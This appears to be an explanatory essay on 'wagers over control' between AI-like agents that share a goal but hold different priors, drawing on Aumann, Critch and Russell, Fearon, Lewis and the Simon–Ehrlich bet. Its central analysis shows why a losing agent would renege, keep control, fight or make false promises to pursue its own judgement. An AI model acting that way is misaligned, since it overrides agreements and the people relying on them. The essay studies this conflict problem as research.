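# Enforcing wagers over control when the losing agent can renege

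## What is a wager over control, and why would agents with the same goal make one?

In a wager over control, two agents agree to let an observable fact determine which of them will control a given set of resources, meaning which will have the power to decide how to use them. They choose a test in advance and run it, and the agent whose prediction does worse must hand control to the other. This transfer is called settlement, and a losing agent that refuses or obstructs it reneges. The subject lies between game theory and research on how advanced AI systems might deal with one another.

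The agents considered here share a goal, unlike the parties to an ordinary bet, who each want the money for themselves. Both agents measure value the same way, and neither gives its own interests special weight. If the goal is to save lives, neither cares which of them does the saving. They can still conflict when their beliefs differ. If one expects the other to use the resources badly, the shared goal gives it a reason to keep the resources out of the other's hands.

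Economic theorists have studied milder versions of this conflict. In their models, much depends on each agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing the relevant evidence. *Slow persuasion* (2019) studies a principal who provides information to an agent. The two typically have a conflict of interest when their priors differ, even if their objectives are the same. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), a decision-maker delegates a choice to one of many experts who all share the decision-maker's goal. The choice of expert matters because experts with different opinions look for different information and may choose differently.

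### Why talking may not end the disagreement

The obvious remedy is for the agents to explain themselves to each other, and a theorem suggests this should work. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This is a strong condition, but two people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other meet it.

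The proof starts with the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. This event divides into the first person's possible states of information. In each state, the first person gives the disputed event the same probability, q₁, because otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The average over those states is therefore also q₁. The same steps for the second person give q₂. Both averages are the probability of the disputed event given the same common-knowledge event, calculated from the same prior, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal. This last step fails if the two people have different priors.

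Aumann's own example illustrates how the theorem removes disagreement that comes from different evidence. Two people start with a uniform prior over the bias of a coin. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are now 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Aumann remarked that reconciling probabilities makes sense in a case like this, but not where people have "innate" differences in priors.

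AI systems from different developers may differ in that way. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this the prior selection problem in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. An AI system's beliefs may be a complicated property of a neural network, many priors may be reasonable, and nothing ensures that separate developers will arrive at the same one. Clifton gives the example of an agent that makes a threat and may or may not have committed itself to carrying it out. The target gives in only if it thinks the commitment is likely enough. If the threatener overestimates how likely the target thinks the commitment is, it makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out, which is the worst outcome for both. This never happens if the two agents have agreed on a prior.

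Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on a rule for deriving a common prior from data that both systems have seen. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities might not be enough, because the target gains by understating its own. Even if two agents had the same goal and agreed to act on the average of their reports, each would expect to do more good by exaggerating its confidence.

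Agents with different priors could try to reach agreement by talking, but it could take a very long time. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with the same prior need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however many possible states of the world there are. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the common prior, and the bound for two agents and one task becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²), again up to a constant, where D is the number of possible states. Fifty independent yes-or-no facts give about 10¹⁵ states. This bound is an upper bound, so particular problems may take fewer messages. But it assumes fully rational agents with unlimited computing power, and the paper finds exponential slowdowns for agents with limited computing power and noisy messages.

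Some theorists argue that rational agents should not have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that differences in subjective probability should come only from differences in information. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, extended the point to agents that have beliefs about where their priors came from. If an agent knows that its prior would have been different for reasons unconnected with the facts, such as a different training run, it has little reason to rely on that prior. Hanson concluded that agents who reason by the rules of probability, and who agree enough about the origins of their priors, must have the same priors. Aaronson similarly asks how much confidence people should place in an opinion if they know that different genes would have given them the opposite one. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary on Hanson's paper, calls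 the argument "not clearly right" but allows that, if right, it strongly supports common priors.

Even on Hanson's view, two agents can keep disagreeing if each thinks its own training is more reliable than the other's. A common prior may not rule out disagreement either. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof also assumes, among other things, that the agents have common knowledge of which prior they share and that each updates on it in the standard way.

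Specialisation could also sustain disagreements. Suppose a community of agents merges all its aims into one utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) and then divides up the work. Each specialist gains knowledge that the others cannot easily check, and specialists start to disagree about where their fields end. A decision theorist may claim to know something about the course of AI that machine learning researchers do not, and the researchers may not believe it. Although everyone is acting in good faith, each side can see a case for imposing its own approach in the disputed area.

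Agents with the same goal can exchange a great deal of evidence and still disagree, because how far each believes the other's reports depends on how credible it finds the other. Aumann's theorem, the usual argument that pooling evidence would lead them to agree, applies to ideal reasoners with common priors. Advanced minds could also combine their memories and let the resulting mind decide. This is close to building a joint successor, a new agent that both parties build and inspect and to which they hand their resources. If neither pooling evidence nor combining memories resolves the disagreement, the agents need a way to decide who is in charge while they still disagree.

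### An example with two plans

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two agents, A and B, both want to save as many lives as possible but have the resources for only one of two plans. The right plan saves 100 lives and the wrong plan saves none. Which plan is right depends on which of two theories is true. A is 90% confident in one theory, B is 90% confident in the other, and whichever agent has control will act on its own theory. They have talked, and each knows how confident the other is. A test favours the true theory with probability 0.8, whichever theory that is, and both agents accept that figure.

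The table gives the value of each arrangement in expected lives saved, by A's probabilities. B's figures are the same with the names exchanged.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| A has control | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| B has control | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Coin flip for control | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 | 50 |
| Fight at even odds that destroys a fifth of the value | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |
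| Wager, if the loser complies | 0.72 × 100 + 0.08 × 100 | 80 |
| Wager, if the loser fights anyway | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |

The wager saves 100 lives whenever the test points to the true theory, because control then goes to the agent that believes it. A thinks there is a 0.72 chance that its own theory is true and the test supports it (0.9 × 0.8), and a 0.08 chance that B's theory is true and the test supports that one (0.1 × 0.8). The total is 0.8, the accuracy of the test. An agent with different opinions about the theories would get the same total if it trusted the test.

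Each agent would rather have control itself, which it values at 90. The other agent values this outcome at 10 and will not accept it when it values a fight at 40. Both agents value the wager at 80.

A lottery assigns control by an event unrelated to the agents' dispute, which spares them a fight but leaves the choice of plan to chance. If they instead wager control on an event that their two theories predict differently, control tends to go to the agent that is right, and each agent expects to be the one that is right.

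The figure of 40 for the fight follows a common way of modelling war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) considers a state that fights over something indivisible. The state wins with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize's value, so it can expect p(1 − d). A lottery at the same odds destroys nothing and would give it p. Both sides therefore prefer the lottery, just as A and B prefer the coin flip at 50 to the fight at 40. The only difference is that Powell's losing state gets nothing, while A puts some value on B's control because B might be right.

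Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derived bets of this sort by asking how a machine should serve two principals with different beliefs. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no other policy would help one principal without hurting the other. In their example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If the policy is instead to give it all to Alice if it is red and all to Bob if it is green, each expects 27. They prove that, in general, a Pareto-optimal policy shifts weight between the principals over time, in proportion to how well each one's prior predicted what the machine observes.

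Alice and Bob are rivals for the cake, but the same mathematics applies to agents who want the same thing. With equal starting weights for A and B, it selects a wager in which the test result decides whose plan the machine carries out. Suppose the test favours A's theory. Each plan's score is the sum of the probabilities that the two agents gave in advance to getting this result and having the plan succeed. A's plan scores 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 and B's plan scores 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20, so the machine should carry out A's plan. If the test favours B's theory, the same calculation selects B's plan.

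### The commitment problem

Critch and Russell attach a condition to contracts of this kind, which is that the principals must remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. If the loser will fight whatever the test shows, the test has no effect on who ends up in control, and the wager is worth no more than the fight. Guaranteed compliance would raise the wager's value to A and B from 40 lives each to 80, so each agent should accept any means of enforcement that reduces that value by less than 40 lives. The loser may well want to fight, because a test that is wrong one time in five can leave it still believing that its own theory is more likely.

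Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states go to war when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer was that states can fail to reach a bargain they would both prefer because "one or more states would have an incentive to renege on the terms". He compared such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of a betrayal cannot retaliate later. A wager over control can also be one-off, since whoever ends up with the resources may never need the other's cooperation again.

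Powell compares such a wager to arbitration. Both parties to a contract dispute will prefer arbitration to an expensive court case if each party's chance of winning is about the same in both. But arbitration is of little use to them if the loser can go to court afterwards or ignore the ruling.

Fearon's states have conflicting interests but would agree about the facts if they shared what they know, whereas A and B have the same interests and disagree about the facts even after sharing. Fearon followed Harsanyi in assuming that fully rational agents with the same information have the same beliefs, so any rational disagreement about who would win a war must come from private information. He attributed disagreements that arise from the complexity of the world to bounded rationality, meaning limited powers of reasoning. The commitment problem can arise both for his states and for A and B, because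 it requires only a bargain that both sides want beforehand and one side will want to break afterwards.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, adapted Fearon's scheme to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the series' second essay, they trace such conflicts to three main causes. Agents may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons not to disclose it. They may be unable to commit credibly to a peaceful settlement. They may also miscoordinate, for example when each has committed in advance to demand terms that the other has committed to refuse.

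The classification would put a wager that the loser will not honour under inability to commit. The essay has a similar case, in which two countries dispute an indivisible holy site and could draw lots for it. After the draw, the loser has no reason to concede unless it is bound by some commitment to honour the result. The classification has no separate category for different priors about the facts, so it can explain why A and B might fail to settle their wager but not why they needed one.

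Clifton and colleagues think AGIs could be much better than people at making credible commitments, for instance by letting a counterpart inspect copies of them. They also warn that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can make such commitments.

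## Why does the loser still think the winner is wrong?

Suppose A and B make their wager and the test favours B's theory. A should now be less confident in its own theory, by an amount that depends on A's odds before the test and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under B's theory than under A's.

A began 90% confident in its own theory, which is odds of 9 to 1. The test favours the true theory with probability 0.8, so a result favouring B's theory is four times as likely if B's theory is true (0.8) as if A's is true (0.2). By Bayes' rule, A divides its odds by 4, leaving odds of 9 to 4, or about 69% confidence.

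If A hands over control, B will carry out its own plan, which saves 100 lives only if B's theory is true. After the test, A puts the chance of that at 31%, so it expects handing over control to save 31 lives and keeping it to save 69. The same test result raised B's confidence in its own theory from 90% to 97%, so B expects A's plan to save about 3 lives. Both agents have seen the same result and agree on how reliable the test is, and neither has made a reasoning mistake.

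A could have foreseen this. Before the test, it gave a probability of 0.18 to losing with a true theory (0.9 × 0.2) and 0.08 to losing with a false one (0.1 × 0.8). It therefore had a 26% chance of losing, and if it lost, its theory would probably still be true. It could also work out that no result would make it prefer B's plan, because a win would raise its confidence in its theory to 97% and a loss would lower it only to 69%. The test can't help A choose between the plans, but A agrees to the wager because the test may lead B to hand over control.

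A would do best if B complied after losing while A remained free to refuse. A would then end up in control whatever the test showed, and would expect 90 lives instead of 80. The difference of 10 lives is A's 26% chance of losing multiplied by the 38 lives A would expect to give up by complying.

### What it takes to change the loser's mind

A loser that can refuse without penalty will want to keep control as long as it thinks its own theory is more likely than not. Its new odds are its prior odds divided by the likelihood ratio, so they fall below even only if the likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds. A result would have to favor the other theory by more than 9 to 1 to change A's mind about who should decide. If a test is equally reliable whichever theory is true, its accuracy must be higher than the loser's prior confidence. An agent that was 99% confident would need to lose a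 test that is right more than 99% of the time, or a series of weaker tests.

A loser gives in more readily when refusing has bad consequences. If refusing leads to the fight described earlier, A expects 40 lives from refusing instead of 69. A still refuses, because it expects only 31 from handing over control.

The table applies the rule to different wagers between A and B. The last column gives the value each agent puts on the wager beforehand if it expects the loser to comply.

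| What the wager turns on | Likelihood ratio against the loser | Loser's confidence in its own theory afterwards | Lives the loser expects from its own plan | Lives the loser expects from the winner's plan | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | 1 | 90% | 90 | 10 | 82 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 4 | 69% | 69 | 31 | 80 |
| A test that is right 90% of the time | 9 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 90 |
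| A test that is right 95% of the time | 19 | 32% | 32 | 68 | 95 |
| A test that is always right | Unlimited | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Two agents can wager on a fact that has no bearing on their dispute. Critch and Russell describe a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, where neither party would base any important decision on the answer. Suppose A is 90% sure that next month will be wet in some distant town, and B is 90% sure that it will be dry. Each expects to win control nine times in ten, so each values the wager at 82 lives (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10), slightly more than it expects from the 80% test. But if the month is wet, B has learned nothing about the two theories. It is still 90% confident in its own, and it now has to accept 10 expected lives when it could have 90, which makes this wager harder to enforce than the 80% test.

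This assumes that the loser learns nothing about its own judgement from a bad forecast. An agent that took the wet month as a sign that it generally predicts badly would also lose some confidence in its theory, so the month's rainfall would not be entirely unrelated to the theory.

At the other extreme, a test that is always right leaves nothing to enforce. The loser learns that its theory is false, and since it wants to save lives, it now wants the winner's plan. It could stay in control and carry out that plan itself. The same is true, at least for this decision, of any test strong enough to convince whichever agent loses. Agents with a shared goal could run such a test and act on the result without wagering anything. They need a wager over control when the test may leave the loser unconvinced, which is also when the loser has a reason to renege.

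### Why agents with different priors should bet anyway

Declining such a wager can still be a mistake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gave the first version of the theorem that Critch and Russell later published together. The theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy for a machine that two parties build to act for both of them. Each party knows what the other believes, and neither wishes to revise its own beliefs any further, which Critch calls a "persistent disagreement".

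Each party judges how good it expects a policy to be by its own beliefs and its own measure of value, and the two expectations can be plotted as a point on a graph. The machine can choose at random between policies at the outset, which lets it reach any point on the straight line between two reachable points, so the reachable points form a convex shape with straight edges. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the part of the boundary where neither party can gain unless the other loses. Any such policy maximises w₁ times the first party's expectation plus w₂ times the second's, for some pair of weights w₁ and w₂.

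The second step treats the weights as the probabilities in an imaginary toss of a biased coin, whose result the machine never sees. With probability w₁, the world works as the first party believes and only that party's values count, and with probability w₂, the same holds for the second party. Maximising the weighted sum is the same as choosing the best policy for a single agent in this situation.

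Third, a single agent learns from what it observes. An observation that the first party thought more probable is evidence that the coin came down on the first party's side. The machine should therefore multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party's prior gave to the observations. At each point it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

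where P₁ is the probability under the first party's prior and E₁[U₁] is the value that the first party would expect from the action, given the observations. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for the second party.

The formula can be applied to the cake example, in which Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Suppose their starting weights are equal, so they drop out of the calculation. If the cake turns out to be red, as Alice expected, giving it all to her scores 27 (0.9 × 30), splitting it scores 20 (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20), and giving it all to Bob scores 3 (0.1 × 30), so Alice gets the cake. If it is green, Bob gets it for the same reason.

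Critch and Russell also prove that no machine with fixed weights can match this. Such a machine gives the whole cake to Alice if her weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and splits it in between. The colour makes no difference, because neither Alice nor Bob cares about it, and at least one of them ends up worse off than under the bet. Fixed weights are enough only if the parties have the same beliefs, because they then give every observation the same probability and the ratio between their weights never changes. This special case is Harsanyi's older theorem about combining people's utilities.

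Critch points out that the theorem does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, and a party will not sign a contract that gives it less than it could get by refusing.

The theorem also does not explain why the party that loses weight would accept the loss. Critch and Russell only add the proviso that the parties "remained willing to uphold the contract". In their model, the machine keeps following its policy. They leave for later work the case where the parties keep some active control over the machine after building it.

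### When both parties want the same thing

The result is simpler if the two parties value outcomes in the same way, because the imaginary coin then determines only whose beliefs are correct. Maximising the weighted sum is then the same as maximising expected value under a weighted average of their priors, w₁P₁ + w₂P₂, so the machine behaves like a single Bayesian agent with that prior.

With equal weights for A and B, this agent starts at 50% for each theory (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). The test raises the agent's probability to 80% for whichever theory the result favours, so the agent follows the test, as in the wager. If the result favours B, the weights become 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B, as the theorem requires, because they began equal and those are the probabilities A and B had given that result. In this example, the agent would also follow the test with unequal starting weights, as long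 as A's was between one-eighth and seven-eighths.

Neither agent shares the machine's beliefs. After the result in B's favour, the machine gives B's theory a probability of 80%, while A gives it 31% and B gives it 97%. A agreed to build the machine and now watches it carry out a plan that A thinks is probably wrong. If A can still interfere with the machine, A has the same reason to do so as it would have for keeping control after losing a direct wager.

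The averaged prior also explains how a wager on the weather can be part of an optimal policy. A machine with this prior is in effect unsure whether A or B understands the world better. If A correctly predicts a wet month, the machine trusts A more on everything, and its probability for A's theory rises from 50% to 82%. This reasoning would be reasonable for a bystander who thought that one of the two was a good forecaster and the other a bad one, but did not know which. B has no such doubt about itself, so it regards the wet month as bad luck.

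### Different priors as different values

Some writers on bargaining between AI systems treat a difference in beliefs as if it were a difference in values, an idea known as "probability as caring". An agent that chooses by expected value multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by the value of the outcome in that state, and only the product affects its choice. An agent that thinks a coin is 90% likely to land heads will therefore make the same choices as one that thinks the coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads.

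A and B can be redescribed this way, with both giving each theory a probability of 50%. A counts each life as 1.8 lives if A's theory is true and as 0.2 if B's is, and B does the reverse. A then values its own plan at 90 (0.5 × 1.8 × 100) and B's at 10 (0.5 × 0.2 × 100), as before. A test that favours B's theory lowers their shared probability for A's theory to 20%. To A, its own plan is now worth 36 (0.2 × 1.8 × 100) and B's 16 (0.8 × 0.2 × 100). The ratio is again 9 to 4, so A still prefers its own plan.

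In this description, A and B agree on all the probabilities but differ over which possible world they care about more. This is why the mathematics that Critch and Russell worked out for two rivals competing for a cake also covers two agents with a shared goal, and why the loser is tempted to renege much as a rival would be. Evidence changes the shared probabilities but not the caring weights, so a strong enough test can outweigh those weights without bringing them closer together.

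The equivalence holds only for choices. If someone asks A for a forecast after the test, A will put its theory at 69%, not at the common figure of 20%. A has also never decided that people's lives matter less if B is right. The redescription also hides the fact that one of the two theories is false, whereas two agents with different values could both be right about all the facts. This difference matters for whether the loser ought to be bound.

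### Two people who paid without being persuaded

The best-known wager of this kind between people was about natural resources. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, believed population growth would soon exhaust them, while the economist Julian Simon believed human ingenuity would find new sources and methods. Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet. Reason's hostile obituary of Ehrlich, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), gives the terms. Ehrlich chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of this basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay him the difference, and if it fell, he would pay Simon.

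Between 1980 and 1990 the world's population grew by 800 million (Marketplace, 2025), but the metals became cheaper. This was partly because people found substitutes, as when companies switched from aluminium to plastic packaging, according to CAI (2014), a local public radio station. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. He enclosed no note, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' review of Paul Sabin's book *The Bet*.

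Ehrlich did not think he had learned anything. "The bet doesn't mean anything," he said, as quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013). He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. This amounts to a claim about the likelihood ratio. A man about to hit the ground and a man who can fly would both feel fine at the tenth floor, so the report does not help distinguish them. Ehrlich likewise thought ten years of falling prices were compatible with later disaster. In a later book he added that he and his colleagues had considered renewable resources a better guide to the state of the planet, and had gone along with the bet anyway. But he had picked the metals himself, and it is hard to know how much weight he would have given the prices if they had risen.

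Ehrlich was willing to bet again. Stephen Schneider, a Stanford colleague, recalled in a piece published by the American Physical Society that in 1995 he and Ehrlich offered to bet Simon that 15 environmental trends would get worse. Simon declined. *Care to Wager Again?*, a two-part study, later worked out who would have won. The first part concluded that the measurable indicators favoured Ehrlich and Schneider. The second extended the data towards the present and found that the evidence shifted towards Simon. A loser can therefore argue, sometimes correctly, that another measure or end date would have changed the result.

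Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, wrote that neither the Ehrlich bet nor another like it had "settled any arguments, proved anything, or changed any minds" (Meadows 1991).

A more recent wager had much higher stakes. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf developed Rootclaim, a method meant to settle disputed questions by putting explicit numbers into Bayes' rule, and offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. One of these was that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. Peter Miller accepted the bet and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author held the stakes in escrow, the two men agreed on two judges with scientific training, who received $5,000 each, and debated for about 15 hours over three sessions. Both judges decided for Miller.

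Wilf said that the debate had not changed his mind. By the time it ended, Rootclaim had updated its analysis and put the probability of a laboratory leak higher than before. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blamed how the judges had combined the two sides' numbers. He wrote that his side had avoided extreme probabilities to allow for error, and that Miller had not. When the judges could not decide between the two sides, he argued, they took something like an average, which favoured Miller. The judges gave a different account, according to Astral Codex Ten, which reports that they treated the calculations as a supplement to their intuitive reasoning.

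Wilf replied to the blog in April 2024 in *COVID origins debate*, calling the view that the evidence favoured an animal origin "completely untrue". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reproduces large parts of the reply. Rootclaim still put the probability of a lab leak at 94%.

The blog's author started at about even odds and ended up 90% confident in an animal origin, so for him the debate shifted the odds by about 9 to 1 against the leak. Someone who began 94% confident in a leak and accepted that ratio would still have ended up 64% confident in it. A loser can therefore keep its opinion without reasoning badly. But Wilf's confidence went up, so he must have disagreed about the strength of the evidence as well. When the blogger compared six people's attempts to calculate the odds, including Wilf's, Miller's and both judges', the answers spanned 23 orders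 of magnitude. A and B agree on how accurate their test is, but people who disagree about a hard question often also disagree about how strong the evidence is.

Wilf also gave a general reason to distrust very large likelihood ratios. Suppose that DNA from a crime scene matches the defendant, and that a random person would match with a probability of one in a billion. The match is still not billion-to-one evidence of guilt, because an innocent defendant could also match through a laboratory error or because someone framed them. The same argument limits how decisive any test between A and B can be. Even if the test never fails when it works properly, A may suspect that it was faulty or that someone tampered with it. A will still prefer its own plan if it thinks such problems had more than a one-in-nine chance of producing the adverse result, given that its theory is true.

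Ehrlich and Wilf both paid without being persuaded, but their cases are weak evidence that a loser would hand over control. Wilf's money was already in escrow. Ehrlich could have kept his, but it was a small sum, and paying it did not give Simon any power over population policy. Some losers also refuse to pay. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute for Historical Review, a Holocaust denial group, once offered $50,000 to anyone who could prove that the Holocaust had happened. An Auschwitz survivor who had seen his family led to the gas chambers came forward, but the group refused to accept this as proof. He had to sue, and he won.

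## Will an agent that cares only about outcomes keep its word?

Before running the test, A and B could promise each other that the loser will hand over control. Neither wants anything for itself, but work in economics and moral philosophy suggests that unselfish agents with strong opinions can be especially hard to hold to a promise.

### How motivation leads to disobedience

*Too Motivated?* (Van den Steen, 2005) models a principal who has authority over an agent. The two have different priors and openly disagree about the best course of action. Van den Steen found that motivating the agent to care more about the project's success can do harm, because it makes the agent less willing to carry out an order it believes to be mistaken.

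In a simplified model, success is worth s to the agent, which thinks its own course will succeed with probability p and the principal's with probability 1 − p. If the penalty for disobeying is f, the agent will disobey when s(2p − 1) > f. If the agent thinks its own course is better, p is above one half, so raising s makes disobedience more attractive. An agent with no stake in the result obeys any order that carries a penalty for refusal.

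Economists also study agents that disobey for private benefit, such as a manager who favours a project because it brings prestige. Paying such a manager for good results helps, because it gives the manager a reason to want what the owner wants. Van den Steen argues that when the two have different priors, the same payment can cause disobedience. In his model, firms give only weak incentive pay to agents who take orders, and a firm may do best to hire people with little motivation of their own. Stronger personal motivation can leave everyone worse off by their own estimates.

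Agents with a shared goal already have the strongest possible stake in the result. After losing, A expects to save 31 lives by complying and 40 by fighting, so a penalty for fighting would deter it only by reducing the expected number saved by more than nine. If the plans could save 100,000 lives instead of 100, the reduction would have to be more than 9,000. A fine wouldn't work, because A has no interests apart from the shared goal for it to damage.

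A loser might also comply half-heartedly. In *The Limits of Authority* (2007), Van den Steen shows that agents work harder when they can follow their own decisions, provided that effort achieves more when the decision is right. Suppose A's help would save 10 more lives if B's plan is right. B expects this help to save 9.7 lives, but A expects it to save only 3.1 and may prefer to spend its effort elsewhere. Settlement is therefore easier when the loser only has to stand aside. The same paper finds that firms whose members openly disagree must rely more on authority, as opposed to incentives, to coordinate, but A and B have no authority above them.

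### A treaty between the Inquisitor and the heretics

In *Mill and milquetoast*, the philosopher David Lewis (1989) describes a conflict much like theirs. He imagines an Inquisitor who wants to maximise human well-being and believes that heresy leads to eternal damnation. The heretics also want to maximise well-being and believe that their teaching benefits everyone who accepts it. Each side therefore sees good reason to suppress the other. Lewis remarks that their disagreement about how to pursue a common aim "is no different, strategically, from a fundamental conflict of aims".

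If the two sides are about equally strong, each may prefer mutual toleration to the gamble of war. Each would most like to suppress the other's creed while having its own tolerated, but the other side would fight back. The worst outcome for each is to tolerate the other's creed while its own is suppressed. As long as neither side can secretly prepare a surprise attack, each keeps the treaty even if it has no sense of honour, because breaking it would end the other's restraint.

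Lewis doubts that strict utilitarians could keep a treaty that depended on honour. If one of them thinks that breaking a sworn promise would give it the upper hand, and that having the upper hand would do the most good, then by its own principles it has to break the promise.

A wager over control is closer to the treaty that depends on honour. Under toleration, both sides keep their strength, and each side's restraint gives the other a reason to continue its own. When a wager is settled, the loser gives up its power and gets nothing further in exchange. Toleration also lets both creeds continue side by side, whereas A and B have the resources for only one plan.

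### Promises among act-utilitarians

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether act-utilitarians, who think the right act is always the one with the best consequences, could rely on promises at all. On such views, as Liberman (2020) explains, a promise matters because it leads someone to expect an act. The promisor should keep it only if meeting this expectation does more good than disappointing it.

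D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that promises would be useless in a society where everyone was a perfectly rational act-utilitarian and knew that everyone else was too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Handout 15* sets out the steps. Keeping a promise does special good only if the other person expects it and has planned accordingly. A perfect act-utilitarian therefore keeps a promise reliably only if it believes the other person expects it to. But the other person reasons the same way, and so expects the promise to be kept only if they think the promisor believes they expect it. Neither the expectation nor the intention can arise without the other, so making the promise changes nothing.

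Hodgson's promisor has no reason either to keep its promise or to break it. A losing agent does have a reason to break its promise, worth about nine lives in the example. So even a successful reply to Hodgson might not give A a reason to comply.

Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he objected that Hodgson lets his utilitarians use only the premises in the description of the case. In Lewis's example, two act-utilitarians are in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one, and the best result comes only if both press the same colour. Lewis argued that the story is consistent with their telling the truth whenever giving the other true beliefs is best. If they do, and one reports having pressed red, the other has a reason to press red.

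In the button case, each person wants the other to know the truth. If A will fight when it loses, it does not want B to know this, because B would then have less reason to make the wager or to honour it. Lewis's kind of truthfulness does not protect B here, because A may judge that a false promise would do more good than a true one.

One of Peter Singer's replies in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972) was that perfect act-utilitarians would rarely have a reason to lie or break promises, because they would lack the usual motives, such as self-interest, malevolence and pride. Adrian Piper disputed this in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (1978), arguing that benevolence is itself a sufficient motive for deception. A, the loser of the wager, supports her point, because it has none of the motives on Singer's list and would still break its promise to save lives.

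Singer also proposed treating a promise as a sincere prediction. Someone who promises to do something would mean that they now believe it will be best, given the other person's expectations, and so predict that they will do it. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout objects that this is less useful than an ordinary promise, because the speaker may change their mind. A and B have a more basic problem. A cannot honestly predict that it would comply after losing, because it already knows that fighting would then look better.

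Singer also replied that keeping promises helps to maintain a valuable practice. The handout answers that one broken promise does little damage to the practice, so other considerations can easily outweigh this reason. For A to comply for this reason, it would have to expect the trust lost by refusing to lead to more than nine deaths. That is possible if many other agents are watching or if A and B will deal with each other again, but their wager may be a one-off.

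Allan Gibbard gave a further reply in his 1971 doctoral dissertation, which Piper describes, and later published the essay *Act-Utilitarian Agreements* (1978). In the dissertation's example, two act-utilitarians agree to play tennis, and each will go to the courts only if the other seems likely enough to come. If both know that people in their society have kept such agreements before, both have reason to go. Gibbard concluded that act-utilitarians would keep most of the agreements they would find it desirable to keep. To explain how the practice could begin, he argued that people would keep early agreements to teach others what to expect.

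Piper replied that Lewis and Gibbard had assumed what they needed to prove. A history of kept agreements presupposes that act-utilitarians can make agreements, which Hodgson denies. She added that Hodgson's people have more options than going to the tennis courts or staying at home. They could also walk the dog or do a headstand, and nothing makes one of these more predictable than another.

She returned to the subject in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. In the chapter *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, she argues that people could not take for granted that they would carry over the habit of keeping promises from an earlier, non-utilitarian society. Once everyone openly judges each act by its consequences, they must decide each time whether to follow the old rule, and the reasons that once favoured it may no longer apply.

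Piper's criticism applies mainly to how promising could begin among agents with no past. Real agents have a past, and Lewis was right that they can reason from it. If A and B have both learned from human language and conduct, for example, each has plenty of evidence about how the other is likely to use the word "promise". But such experience helps only when both sides want their expectations to match. A record of tennis players turning up for matches they wanted to play would give B little evidence about a player who had come to believe that turning up would lead to deaths.

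Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proposed changing utilitarianism. He thought utilitarians were trying to satisfy two demands that traditional versions of their theory could not reconcile: that each person act for the best in their own circumstances, and that each group act together for the best in its circumstances. Under his co-operative utilitarianism, an agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how those outside it will behave.

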